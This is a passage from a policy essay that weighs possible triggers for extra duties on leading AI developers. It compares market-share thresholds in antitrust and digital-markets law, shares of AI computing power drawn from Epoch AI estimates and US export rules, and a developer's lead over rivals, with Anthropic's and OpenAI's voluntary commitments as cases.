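| EU dominance (case law and guidelines) | Presumption at about 50%; dominance unlikely below 40% | The company must not abuse its position |
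| EU gatekeeper status (law) | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus a test of company size | Standing duties towards users and other businesses |
| UK strategic market status (law) | Substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, plus a turnover test | The regulator can write rules for that company |
| US deposit cap (law) | More than 10% of the country's bank deposits | Regulators must refuse most interstate bank mergers |
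| EU AI Act's reach criterion (law) | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Presumption that a model has a high impact on the EU market |

The American merger figures come from guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the agencies lowered the HHI threshold from 2,500 to 1,800 and the required rise from 200 to 100. The legal news site JD Supra reports that they also added the presumption based on a 30 per cent share. In the five-company example, the leader would meet both presumptions if it bought the smallest company. The two smallest companies could merge without meeting either, because the HHI would rise by exactly 100 and the rise must exceed 100.

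The Trump administration has kept these guidelines. The Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain* (2025) quotes the FTC's explanation that constant rewriting is expensive and damages the agencies' credibility. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) reports that they were still in place that October, though the firm doubted that current officials would rely on all the theories in them. The guidelines do not bind courts. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lower courts read the merger statute as concerned mainly with economic welfare, so a judge might not block an AI merger only because it would give someone too much political power.

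In Europe, the 50 per cent figure comes from the Court of Justice, which held in *AKZO* (1991) that a share that large is evidence of dominance except in exceptional circumstances. The lower figure comes from guidance the European Commission issued in 2008. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* explains that the Commission left it out of a draft revision but restored it in the final text. That text, the Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), has applied since October. Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation* (2026) explains that a company below 40 per cent can still be dominant if new competitors face high barriers, its customers find it hard to switch, or it controls a set of closely linked products.

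Antitrust law prohibits abusing a dominant position, not holding one. In June 2026, for example, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp while it investigates whether blocking them was an abuse. The order protects smaller AI companies from a powerful messaging company, but it doesn't require anyone to make a model safer.

The British test is broader. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company strategic market status in a digital activity. The company must have turnover above £25 billion globally or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA looks at least five years ahead to decide whether the company's market power is entrenched. A position of strategic significance can include the ability to influence how other companies behave, which is closer to power over others than any measure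 of sales is.

The deposit cap is the simplest measure. Since 1994, American regulators have generally had to refuse an interstate bank merger that would leave one bank with more than a tenth of the nation's deposits. They add up figures that every insured bank already reports, and do not have to predict prices or prove harm. An exception for failing banks allowed JPMorgan Chase to buy First Republic in 2023, although JPMorgan was already above the cap.

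The AI Act's criterion is the only one of the six written for AI. The Commission uses it in deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk", a status that obliges the developer to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Like a spending test, this threshold does not depend on how many rivals the developer has.

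### Growth without a merger

Suppose the leader in the five-company market grows from 40 to 70 per cent because customers prefer its model. One rival closes, and the other three keep 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The HHI rises from 2,750 to 5,250, the same as in a market of about 1.9 equal-sized companies. This is far above the 1,800 line, but the merger presumptions do not apply because no merger has taken place. The deposit cap does not cover this kind of growth either, so a bank may pass 10 per cent by attracting customers.

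American monopolisation law does not fill the gap. In a footnote to their guidelines, the agencies say they will infer from a 50 per cent market share that a company has or is approaching monopoly power, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*. But monopoly power alone is not an offence. Under a 1966 Supreme Court test, the government must also show that the company acquired or kept its power wilfully, rather than through a better product, business skill or historical accident. In practice, this means proving conduct that shuts out competitors.

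This rule makes sense for most markets, because the law should not punish a company for making something people want. But it is a poor fit for power concentration. A developer could end up as a government's only source of advanced AI, with nobody able to check its work, whether it won honestly or cheated.

Companies can also combine without a legal merger. In a "reverse acquihire", a large company hires a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology, so the start-up still exists but can't compete. Mondaq's *FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Premerger Form* reports that the American agencies have asked whether companies should have to notify them of such deals. If so, the agencies would learn about more of the deals that reduce the number of competitors, but they still couldn't act against a leading company that grew on its own.

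Gatekeeper status and strategic market status are the better models for a control-based trigger because they depend on a company's present position, however it got there, and do not require proof of misconduct.

### Attempts to make AI services gatekeepers

The DMA applies only to a fixed list of "core platform services", such as search engines, app stores, web browsers and virtual assistants. To be presumed a gatekeeper, a company must offer a listed service in at least three EU countries and have either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the past three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of those years.

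Generative AI is not on the list. A white paper from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, points out that a company offering only an AI service cannot become a gatekeeper, however large it grows, unless the service fits an existing category. Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* describes two ways the rules could still cover AI. An AI provider could offer something that counts as a listed service, such as a virtual assistant, or an existing gatekeeper could build AI into a service the Commission has already designated.

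In its April 2026 review, the Commission left the list and the thresholds unchanged. It promised to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants, according to the question-and-answer page of its *DMA Review*. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the review a missed opportunity on AI and cloud computing. The Commission has gone further on cloud services. Mayer Brown reports that in June the Commission reached a preliminary finding that it could designate two of them as important gateways, although neither meets the numerical thresholds.

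The thresholds can also catch services that matter little. In an annual report on the DMA, the European Commission says that several services met the figures but were not important gateways. In 2025 it also released Meta's Marketplace, which had fallen below the thresholds. A trigger for AI would need a similar mix of fixed numbers and judgment, with a way out for companies that lose their lead. The use of judgment leads to litigation. TikTok has challenged its designation in the EU's highest court, where an adviser recommended in October 2026 that it lose. The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label* reports his view that people's use of other social networks does not in itself show that TikTok is unimportant. An AI company could expect the same answer if it argued that its users also try other chatbots.

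For now, the DMA affects AI mainly by helping companies that challenge older ones. In July 2026 the Commission told Google to open features of its Android phone software to rival AI assistants and to share search data with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed both decisions. The rivals that benefit could include leading AI developers, so a rule against dominance in search and phone software can strengthen a company that is already ahead in AI. This is a reason to choose carefully which market a trigger measures.

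In August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under special rules through a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and other risks to society. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to count as a "very large online search engine" under that law. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks to elections, public security and fundamental rights, undergo a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 per cent of global revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

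These duties address concerns about power better than most of the DMA's duties, which are about fair dealing between businesses. But the trigger, 45 million monthly users in the EU, is another measure of reach and doesn't depend on the number of rivals.

### How the choice of market changes the answer

To calculate a company's market share, regulators first have to define the market. They usually start by imagining one company that sells every product in some group, such as AI coding assistants. If that company could profitably raise its prices by a small but lasting amount, typically 5 per cent, the group counts as a market. If too many customers would switch to general chatbots for the increase to be profitable, regulators add chatbots to the group and repeat the test.

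Asking how customers would respond to a 5 per cent price increase works poorly for AI. Their response is hard to observe when the price of a given quality halves in a year, and many people pay nothing. Regulators can ask about a fall in quality instead, but the products change so often that the answer may be out of date before a case ends.

The OECD says that data on actual market shares is difficult to obtain, which is partly why it counts developers and models instead. Share could be measured by revenue, users or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the results could differ widely. Suppose company A runs a popular free chatbot, company B sells expensive coding tools to businesses, and company C sells cheap models that customers run in bulk. A could have the most users, B the most revenue and C the most tokens.

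| Measure (invented figures) | A | B | C | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 70% | 10% | 20% | 5,400 |
| Share of revenue | 40% | 45% | 15% | 3,850 |
| Share of tokens | 25% | 35% | 40% | 3,450 |

Each company leads on a different measure. A trigger set at 50 per cent would cover company A if the law counted users, but no company if it counted revenue or tokens. Every company would have a good argument for a measure that exempted it. None of the three measures shows which company has the most capable model.

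The figures for ChatGPT show the same difficulty. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, but this counts only people who used ChatGPT's search function. The count depends on treating the product as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, recall arguing for this in 2023 because the law covers any service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web. Classification was easy to defend because the law required only a large enough number of users. A market share would also have required figures for every competitor, counted the same way.

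One way around this problem is to count capable rivals. In draft merger guidelines published in April 2026, the Commission proposed an "innovation shield" for certain deals involving innovative start-ups. According to Mayer Brown, one condition is that at least three independent competitors with comparable ability to innovate remain after the merger. A control-based trigger could reverse this test and impose duties when fewer than three comparable rivals remain, even without a merger. Officials have indicated that they will probably revise the shield, and "comparable" would need a definition. But the count would at least measure the ability to build new AI, which matters more for power than last year's sales.

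### A model with no customers

A model that a developer keeps for its own use has no market share. It has no buyers, revenue or registered business users, so a trigger that relied on any of these would miss it.

The measures can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a developer has 55 per cent of sales and its two rivals have 25 and 20, which gives an HHI of 4,050. The developer then withdraws its best model from sale and reserves it for internal work. Some customers leave, and the shares become 30, 39 and 31 per cent. The HHI falls to 3,382, and the developer drops below both European markers for dominance. By these measures the market has become more competitive, even though only one company can now use the strongest AI.

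A law could count the tokens that developers process for themselves as well as those they sell. This would rely on companies to report their internal use honestly, and a token from a small, cheap model would count as much as one from the most powerful system. Computing power is a better common unit because a developer needs chips whether it sells its models' work or uses it internally.

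## Share of computing power

A compute-share trigger could be based on a share of the world's AI computing power or of a narrower stock that a law defines. Like a market-share trigger, it is inferred from precedent. The closest precedent is an American export rule that capped the share of its computing power that a company could locate abroad.

### The case for counting chips

AI chips are physical objects, and few companies can make them. Stead and Hobbs write that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors. Regulators could therefore count chips more easily than they can define a market for AI.

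Developers need chips both to train models and to run them, but running them matters more for power concentration. If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, that company can run roughly ten times as many AI programmers, researchers or hackers at once. Sales reflect only part of a company's computing power, because it also uses chips for its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and its own research and training.

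A share of world compute measures a company's position relative to others, whereas the training-compute thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 are based on the number of operations used to train one model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. Each H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second. At that rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, that many H100s would perform California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eight hours. A fixed threshold becomes easier to reach every year, but if every company triples its chips, nobody's share changes.

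### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips separately from who uses them. It converts all chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds, so a million of Google's seventh-generation chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million.

Five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

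These figures are estimates because chip companies rarely publish what each customer bought. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta say they spend on equipment. It assigns Google and Amazon the chips they design for themselves. The resulting ranges are fairly wide. The estimate for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

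Stead and Hobbs write that "just three companies", Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of global AI compute. This is probably a misstatement of Epoch AI's claim that all five companies together hold about two-thirds. On Epoch AI's numbers, the three hold less than that, since Meta has roughly 10 of the five companies' 71 percentage points and Oracle has some of the rest. CIO Dive reports 58 per cent for the same three companies, but that is their share of the largest cloud companies' data-centre capacity, not of AI chips.

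Stead and Hobbs also write that Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Their source is probably Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that tracks spending on each designer's chips. But Nvidia sells most of its chips to other companies, so the figure shows who could cut off the supply, but little about who owns the chips.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so they barely appear in the ownership figures. In September 2026, Epoch AI published its first full set of estimates of compute use, covering the end of 2025. Converting these estimates to shares requires a world total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a delay of one quarter, which leaves about 16 million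 in operation. A delay of two quarters leaves about 12 million. The last two columns below show the median estimates as shares of the 16 million and 12 million totals.

| Developer | Median use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | 13% |
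| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | 5% |

Together the five developers used 38 per cent of the larger total or 51 per cent of the smaller one. No developer was close to 30 per cent on its own, and OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind was well within the margin of error.

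The quality of the evidence varies a lot between companies. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that to a number of chips, using the power each type of chip draws and the mix Nvidia was selling. The result is 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which is close enough to support the first figure. Anthropic's figure depends mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, its chief rival, estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, the main difficulty is guessing how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI rather than to advertising, recommendations or cloud customers.

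The shares may not stay this low. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In its May article, Epoch AI works through a deliberately naive example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples. They would have about 80 per cent within five years. If each started with 10 per cent, each would pass 30 per cent in a little under four years. Epoch AI doubts that this growth can last that long, because the leaders would run out of other companies' chips to rent and could then grow only as fast as the industry builds new ones. Still, a compute-share trigger that no company meets today could apply by the end of the decade.

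### One stock of chips, two answers

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. A cloud company owns 40 of them and leases 25 to an AI developer, which also owns 5. A law imposes duties on any company with a share of 30 per cent or more.

| What the law counts | Cloud company | Developer | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute owned | 40% | 5% | The cloud company |
| Compute used | 15% (40 − 25) | 30% (5 + 25) | The developer |
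| Compute owned or used | 40% | 30% | Both |

Under the third rule, the leased units count twice. This would distort a concentration index, which needs shares that add up to 100 percent, but it is not a problem for a simple threshold.

Whether to count use or ownership depends on which power the law is meant to address. Use is the better measure of what a company can do now. The developer decides what the 25 leased units do, so it can train the strongest model or run the most copies. Ownership shows who could take that ability away. The cloud company can refuse to renew the lease, and it could then use all 40 units itself or hand them to a favoured customer.

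A trigger based only on ownership would be a mistake for frontier AI today. It would miss OpenAI and Anthropic at almost any threshold, while a 25 per cent threshold might cover Google, even though its own laboratory used perhaps a tenth of the world's compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a rival developer that is now part of SpaceX. An ownership trigger would not count this deal, because it did not change who owned the data centre.

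"Use" also needs a careful definition. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and Amazon and Google do the same with Anthropic's. Epoch AI includes this compute in Anthropic's total, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out of OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not. Including or excluding it can change an estimate by 10 to 25 per cent. Counting compute by who pays for it is sensible for tracking spending, but a rule about power would do better to count it by who can decide how it is used. A developer may be unable to switch a cloud partner's servers from answering customers to doing its research, and in that case the servers add little to what the developer could do in secret.

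A measure of computing power should probably count Google as a whole instead of Google DeepMind, because Google's management could move chips from video recommendations to a frontier model. Chips that outside customers have already rented would be harder to take back, so they should count towards the customers' shares.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government has written percentage limits on AI compute into a regulation once, in the AI Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule was meant to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries.

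Part of the rule set national limits on chip imports. Governments that aligned their export controls and security policies with Washington's could double their limit, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Other limits applied to companies with a special status that let them build data centres in many countries under one approval. BIS set three caps for them:

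- Such a company could place at most 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside a listed group of trusted countries.
- It could place at most 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.
- If it had its headquarters in the United States, at least half of its computing power had to stay there.

An American company with a million identical chips could therefore have put up to 500,000 of them abroad. It could have put up to 250,000 of those in countries outside the trusted group, but no more than 70,000 in any one such country.

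Each cap was a percentage of the company's own total, so the caps limited where a company could put its chips but not how many it could own. A company with 90% of the world's AI chips would have complied as long as it kept enough of them at home. The number of chips allowed in each country also rose as a company grew. If the company in the example had doubled its chips to two million, its limit for one country would have risen from 70,000 to 140,000.

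The rule was never tested in practice, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out that the rule remained legally in effect for the time being. It was formally rescinded only by a new regulation, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates to 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the change also abolished the special data-centre status that the caps were part of.

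Parts of the Diffusion Rule are still useful as precedent for drafting. It used a common unit for different chips (total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation), set reporting dates, and defined the company to include every parent and subsidiary. However, it counted chips by ownership, so it doesn't help with the leasing problem.

### Counting access

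The November regulation does count compute by access. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company that is based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8), so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure.

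According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, because no chip or software reached the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, so a court may have to decide whether it already had that power.

A compute-share trigger that counted use could borrow the BIS regulation's rules against evasion. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the regulation's 750-chip limit covers "linked" data centres that share work, and access through intermediaries. A data centre that later starts serving a restricted company needs a new authorisation for chips it already has. But the limit is a fixed number, far below a frontier developer's million or more chips. The regulation is meant to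 keep restricted companies from getting started, and it does not measure whether anyone has pulled ahead.

### When more chips do not mean better AI

A developer with better methods can do more with the same amount of compute. Suppose one company has 10 units of compute and a rival with an equally good model has 40. If the smaller company learns to run its model with a quarter of the compute its rival needs, the two can run the same number of copies, even though the smaller company's share of compute is still a quarter of its rival's.

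Epoch AI's estimates illustrate the gap between compute and capability. Meta's laboratory used about 84 per cent as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as spending heavily to catch up in frontier AI. A trigger set low enough to cover Anthropic might well have covered Meta too, even though Meta had no exclusive capabilities to protect.

The objection is weaker over longer periods, because methods spread. Once the rival in the example adopts the more efficient technique, its fourfold advantage in chips again lets it run four times as many copies. Compute share is therefore a better guide to who could dominate than to who currently has the best model. I would give priority to a direct measure of lead where it conflicts with compute share, and treat a high share mainly as a reason to look more closely.

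### Unequal chips and uncertain totals

Chips also differ in ways that peak speed does not measure, such as memory and software quality. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training, where raw speed is usually the limit. They are less reliable for running models, the use that determines how many copies a company can run at once.

The unit can matter a lot. Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 74 per cent of OpenAI's by electrical power and 68 per cent in H100-equivalents, but its reported spending on cloud computing over the year was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have paid less for its chips or added much of its capacity late in the year. A law would have to specify one unit and a published conversion for each chip, and even then it should not treat shares of 29 and 31 per cent as very different.

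Because chips are sold before they are put into operation, mixing the two counts can distort a company's share of computing power. Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and about 4 million of the 16 million in operation. Its share is 25 per cent either way. Dividing the 5 million sold by the 16 million in operation would give 31 per cent and lead to the wrong conclusion that Google had passed a 30 per cent threshold.

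Hidden chips are only a limited problem for measuring an actor's share of computing power. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. That is a serious breach of export controls, but it amounts to only about half of 1 per cent of the 20 million, so it hardly changes anyone else's share. An actor would have to hide about 4.8 million H100-equivalents to hold 30 per cent of the operating total in secret. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, those chips would draw more than 5 gigawatts, which would be very hard to conceal.

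Publicly known foreign stocks of chips are harder to deal with, because a national regulator can't make foreign companies report them. The regulator could count only chips within its own jurisdiction, but this would overstate a domestic company's share of the world total. Alternatively, it could publish an official estimate of the world total each year, so that companies at least knew in advance which figure the law would use. Cloud companies' records could supply some of the evidence for that estimate.

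### Splitting the chips among affiliates

A developer could try to divide its chips among subsidiaries that each stay below the trigger, but this would not work under the Diffusion Rule's definition of a company.

Looser arrangements, such as joint ventures, are harder to cover. In September 2025 BIS published an "Affiliates Rule" that extended export restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by restricted parties, adding their stakes together. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that within two months, during trade talks with China, BIS suspended the rule until November 2026. A similar ownership test would cover many joint ventures, but not one in which a developer held 40 per cent of the equity and had the exclusive right to use the chips. Counting chips by who has the right to use them would cover that venture,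 because the contract gives the developer control of the chips whatever its stake.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose treating separate legal entities as one developer if they formally collaborate on a model. They also want developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. They cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as an example of what narrow accounting can hide. Its reported direct development cost of under $6 million left out the cost of a stronger model that DeepSeek had used to teach it.

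Their proposed exemption for compute used only to reduce risks to society would not transfer well to a share trigger. It is meant to keep the law from discouraging safety work, and it makes sense when counting the compute that went into a finished model. But a company could run safety tests on its chips one week and train a more powerful model on them the next, so the chips should count towards its share in both weeks.

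The rule on combining partners' computing power also needs limits if a law applies it to whole companies. Anthropic rents compute from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, which all develop their own AI. Adding up everything the four companies hold would treat competitors that do not control one another as a single large company. A workable law would combine companies' chips only where one company can direct how another's are used, or where they are jointly training a model, and it would count only the chips involved.

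## Lead over competitors

A lead trigger depends on how long the closest rival would need to build a model as good as the leader's best. If the rival would need eight months, the lead is eight months, regardless of how many chips or customers either company has. Anthropic's voluntary commitment uses this kind of trigger but does not specify a number of months.

### Why a lead might justify stricter duties

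While a long lead lasts, nobody else can match the leader's models or reliably check them, and the leader can use the time to make its position permanent. A few weeks is probably too short for the methods Forethought describes, such as buying up chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors, but a year might be enough.

A developer with a long lead also loses less by being cautious. If a developer can't yet show that its new model is safe, it might need three months to fix the problem. If its closest rival is one month behind, the developer will be two months behind when it finishes, and the world will have had an equally capable model for those two months anyway. If the rival is a year behind, the developer will still be nine months ahead. The lead is therefore the longest that one company's pause can delay the arrival of a model that capable, assuming its rivals don't change their pace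 in response.

This is a good reason to ask more of a clear leader than of a company in a close race. But the extra duty may fall on the most careful developer, and it gives every developer a reason to hide its best results. Amodei also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and anyone who agrees will want to keep a lead over Chinese developers rather than give it up by delaying. These objections apply mostly to a duty to delay. A duty to admit inspectors would reduce the leader's lead much less.

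### Anthropic's commitments on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes three situations involving competitors. Two of them depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed or will imminently develop a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
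| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

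If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises that its safety argument will follow the lines of its industry-wide recommendations, including the controls on the chief executive. Normally, Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone.

The appendix's stated aims are to contain catastrophic risk and avoid a "race to the bottom" on safety, not to limit Anthropic's own power. If Anthropic could show that catastrophic risk was contained, it could keep a two-year lead and become the only supplier to several governments without having to do anything more under this commitment. A delay would still reduce concentration of power as a side effect, because rivals would catch up by a month for every month the leader waited.

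In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival. Suppose Anthropic and one competitor both have highly capable models, and the competitor cannot show that its model is safe. The commitment for a leader does not apply, because Anthropic is not alone in the lead. The commitment to match careful rivals does not apply either, because it requires every competitor with a highly capable model to have a strong safety case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks fit, but neither statement commits it to pausing.

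The leader's commitment also requires stronger evidence to start than to end. Anthropic needs "clear evidence" that no competitor is close before the commitment applies, but it can end the delay once it no longer believes its lead is significant. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant". Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgment. If the evidence about rivals is poor, the commitment will probably never start. A stricter version would require a developer with a highly capable model to delay unless it had good evidence that a competitor was close.

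Anthropic makes this judgment about itself and can change the rule. Its board approves changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, two of which changed the definition of the automated-research threshold that the appendix relies on. It addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so a breach of the appendix would probably not in itself expose the company to a fine under that law.

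### Whether Anthropic has reached the condition

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its automated-research threshold, so the commitment for a leader may already apply. The company based that decision on what it expected from future models, which arguably fits the words "will imminently develop". Zinner notes that the filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic means or when it expects them to accelerate research, so an outsider can't tell how imminent they are.

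The condition about competitors is harder to meet. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards a model that can advance AI research on its own by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. That date is 16 months after Anthropic's announcement. If 16 months counts as "soon", Anthropic would not be in the lead under its policy, even if OpenAI was well behind. OpenAI could miss its target or reach it early, and its target differs from Anthropic's threshold.

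Better evidence about a rival would be hard to get. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff, and was still unsure how fast the company was accelerating. A competitor lacks that access, and Anthropic's redactions leave it with little evidence. If every leading developer were equally careful not to help its rivals, none could learn enough about the others to know whether it was far ahead.

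Anthropic has delayed training a model without being certain of its position relative to competitors. In November it postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* also reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no safety incident had caused it. The delay is some evidence that a frontier developer will give up time for safety, but a developer can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses.

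### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a different promise about leads in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

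Anthropic's commitment calls for the leader to wait, whereas OpenAI's Charter calls for a company that is behind to stop competing. If OpenAI stopped, the leader could do safety work without being overtaken by it.

It could also concentrate power much further. If OpenAI had put its resources behind Anthropic at the end of 2025, the combined project would have used about 18 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power, compared with 11 per cent for OpenAI alone, according to Epoch AI's estimates. The world would also have lost one of the few organisations able to check the leader's work. An agreement between two large competitors to stop competing would probably interest antitrust authorities.

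The Charter is a voluntary promise that is open to interpretation. OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. It has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the frontier, which it could justify by arguing that each fails at least one of these conditions.

### Clauses that let developers relax

Several frameworks have also let a developer do less if its rivals do less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework includes an exception for cases where a rival's system lacks safeguards. To use it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is looser, and the company's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

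Anthropic's 2025 policy had a comparable exception. If another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, while acknowledging the overall risk and pressing the US government to act. The current policy instead lets Anthropic argue that its marginal risk is low.

Anthropic can use that argument to justify going ahead when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, but it must then explain the decision in its regular risk report. The report must compare the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe any benefits of continuing to advance the frontier. It must also describe what the company has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. This comparison is the closest the policy comes to requiring Anthropic to measure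 its lead. But the requirement applies when Anthropic relies on its competitors being comparable, which is when it is least likely to be far ahead.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for some dangers. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, blocking the same help in a second model protects few people and inconveniences many legitimate users. The risk is that developers gradually weaken their safeguards, each citing the least careful developer. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its competitor limits this risk, but a company could meet that condition by being only slightly more protective than the least careful developer.

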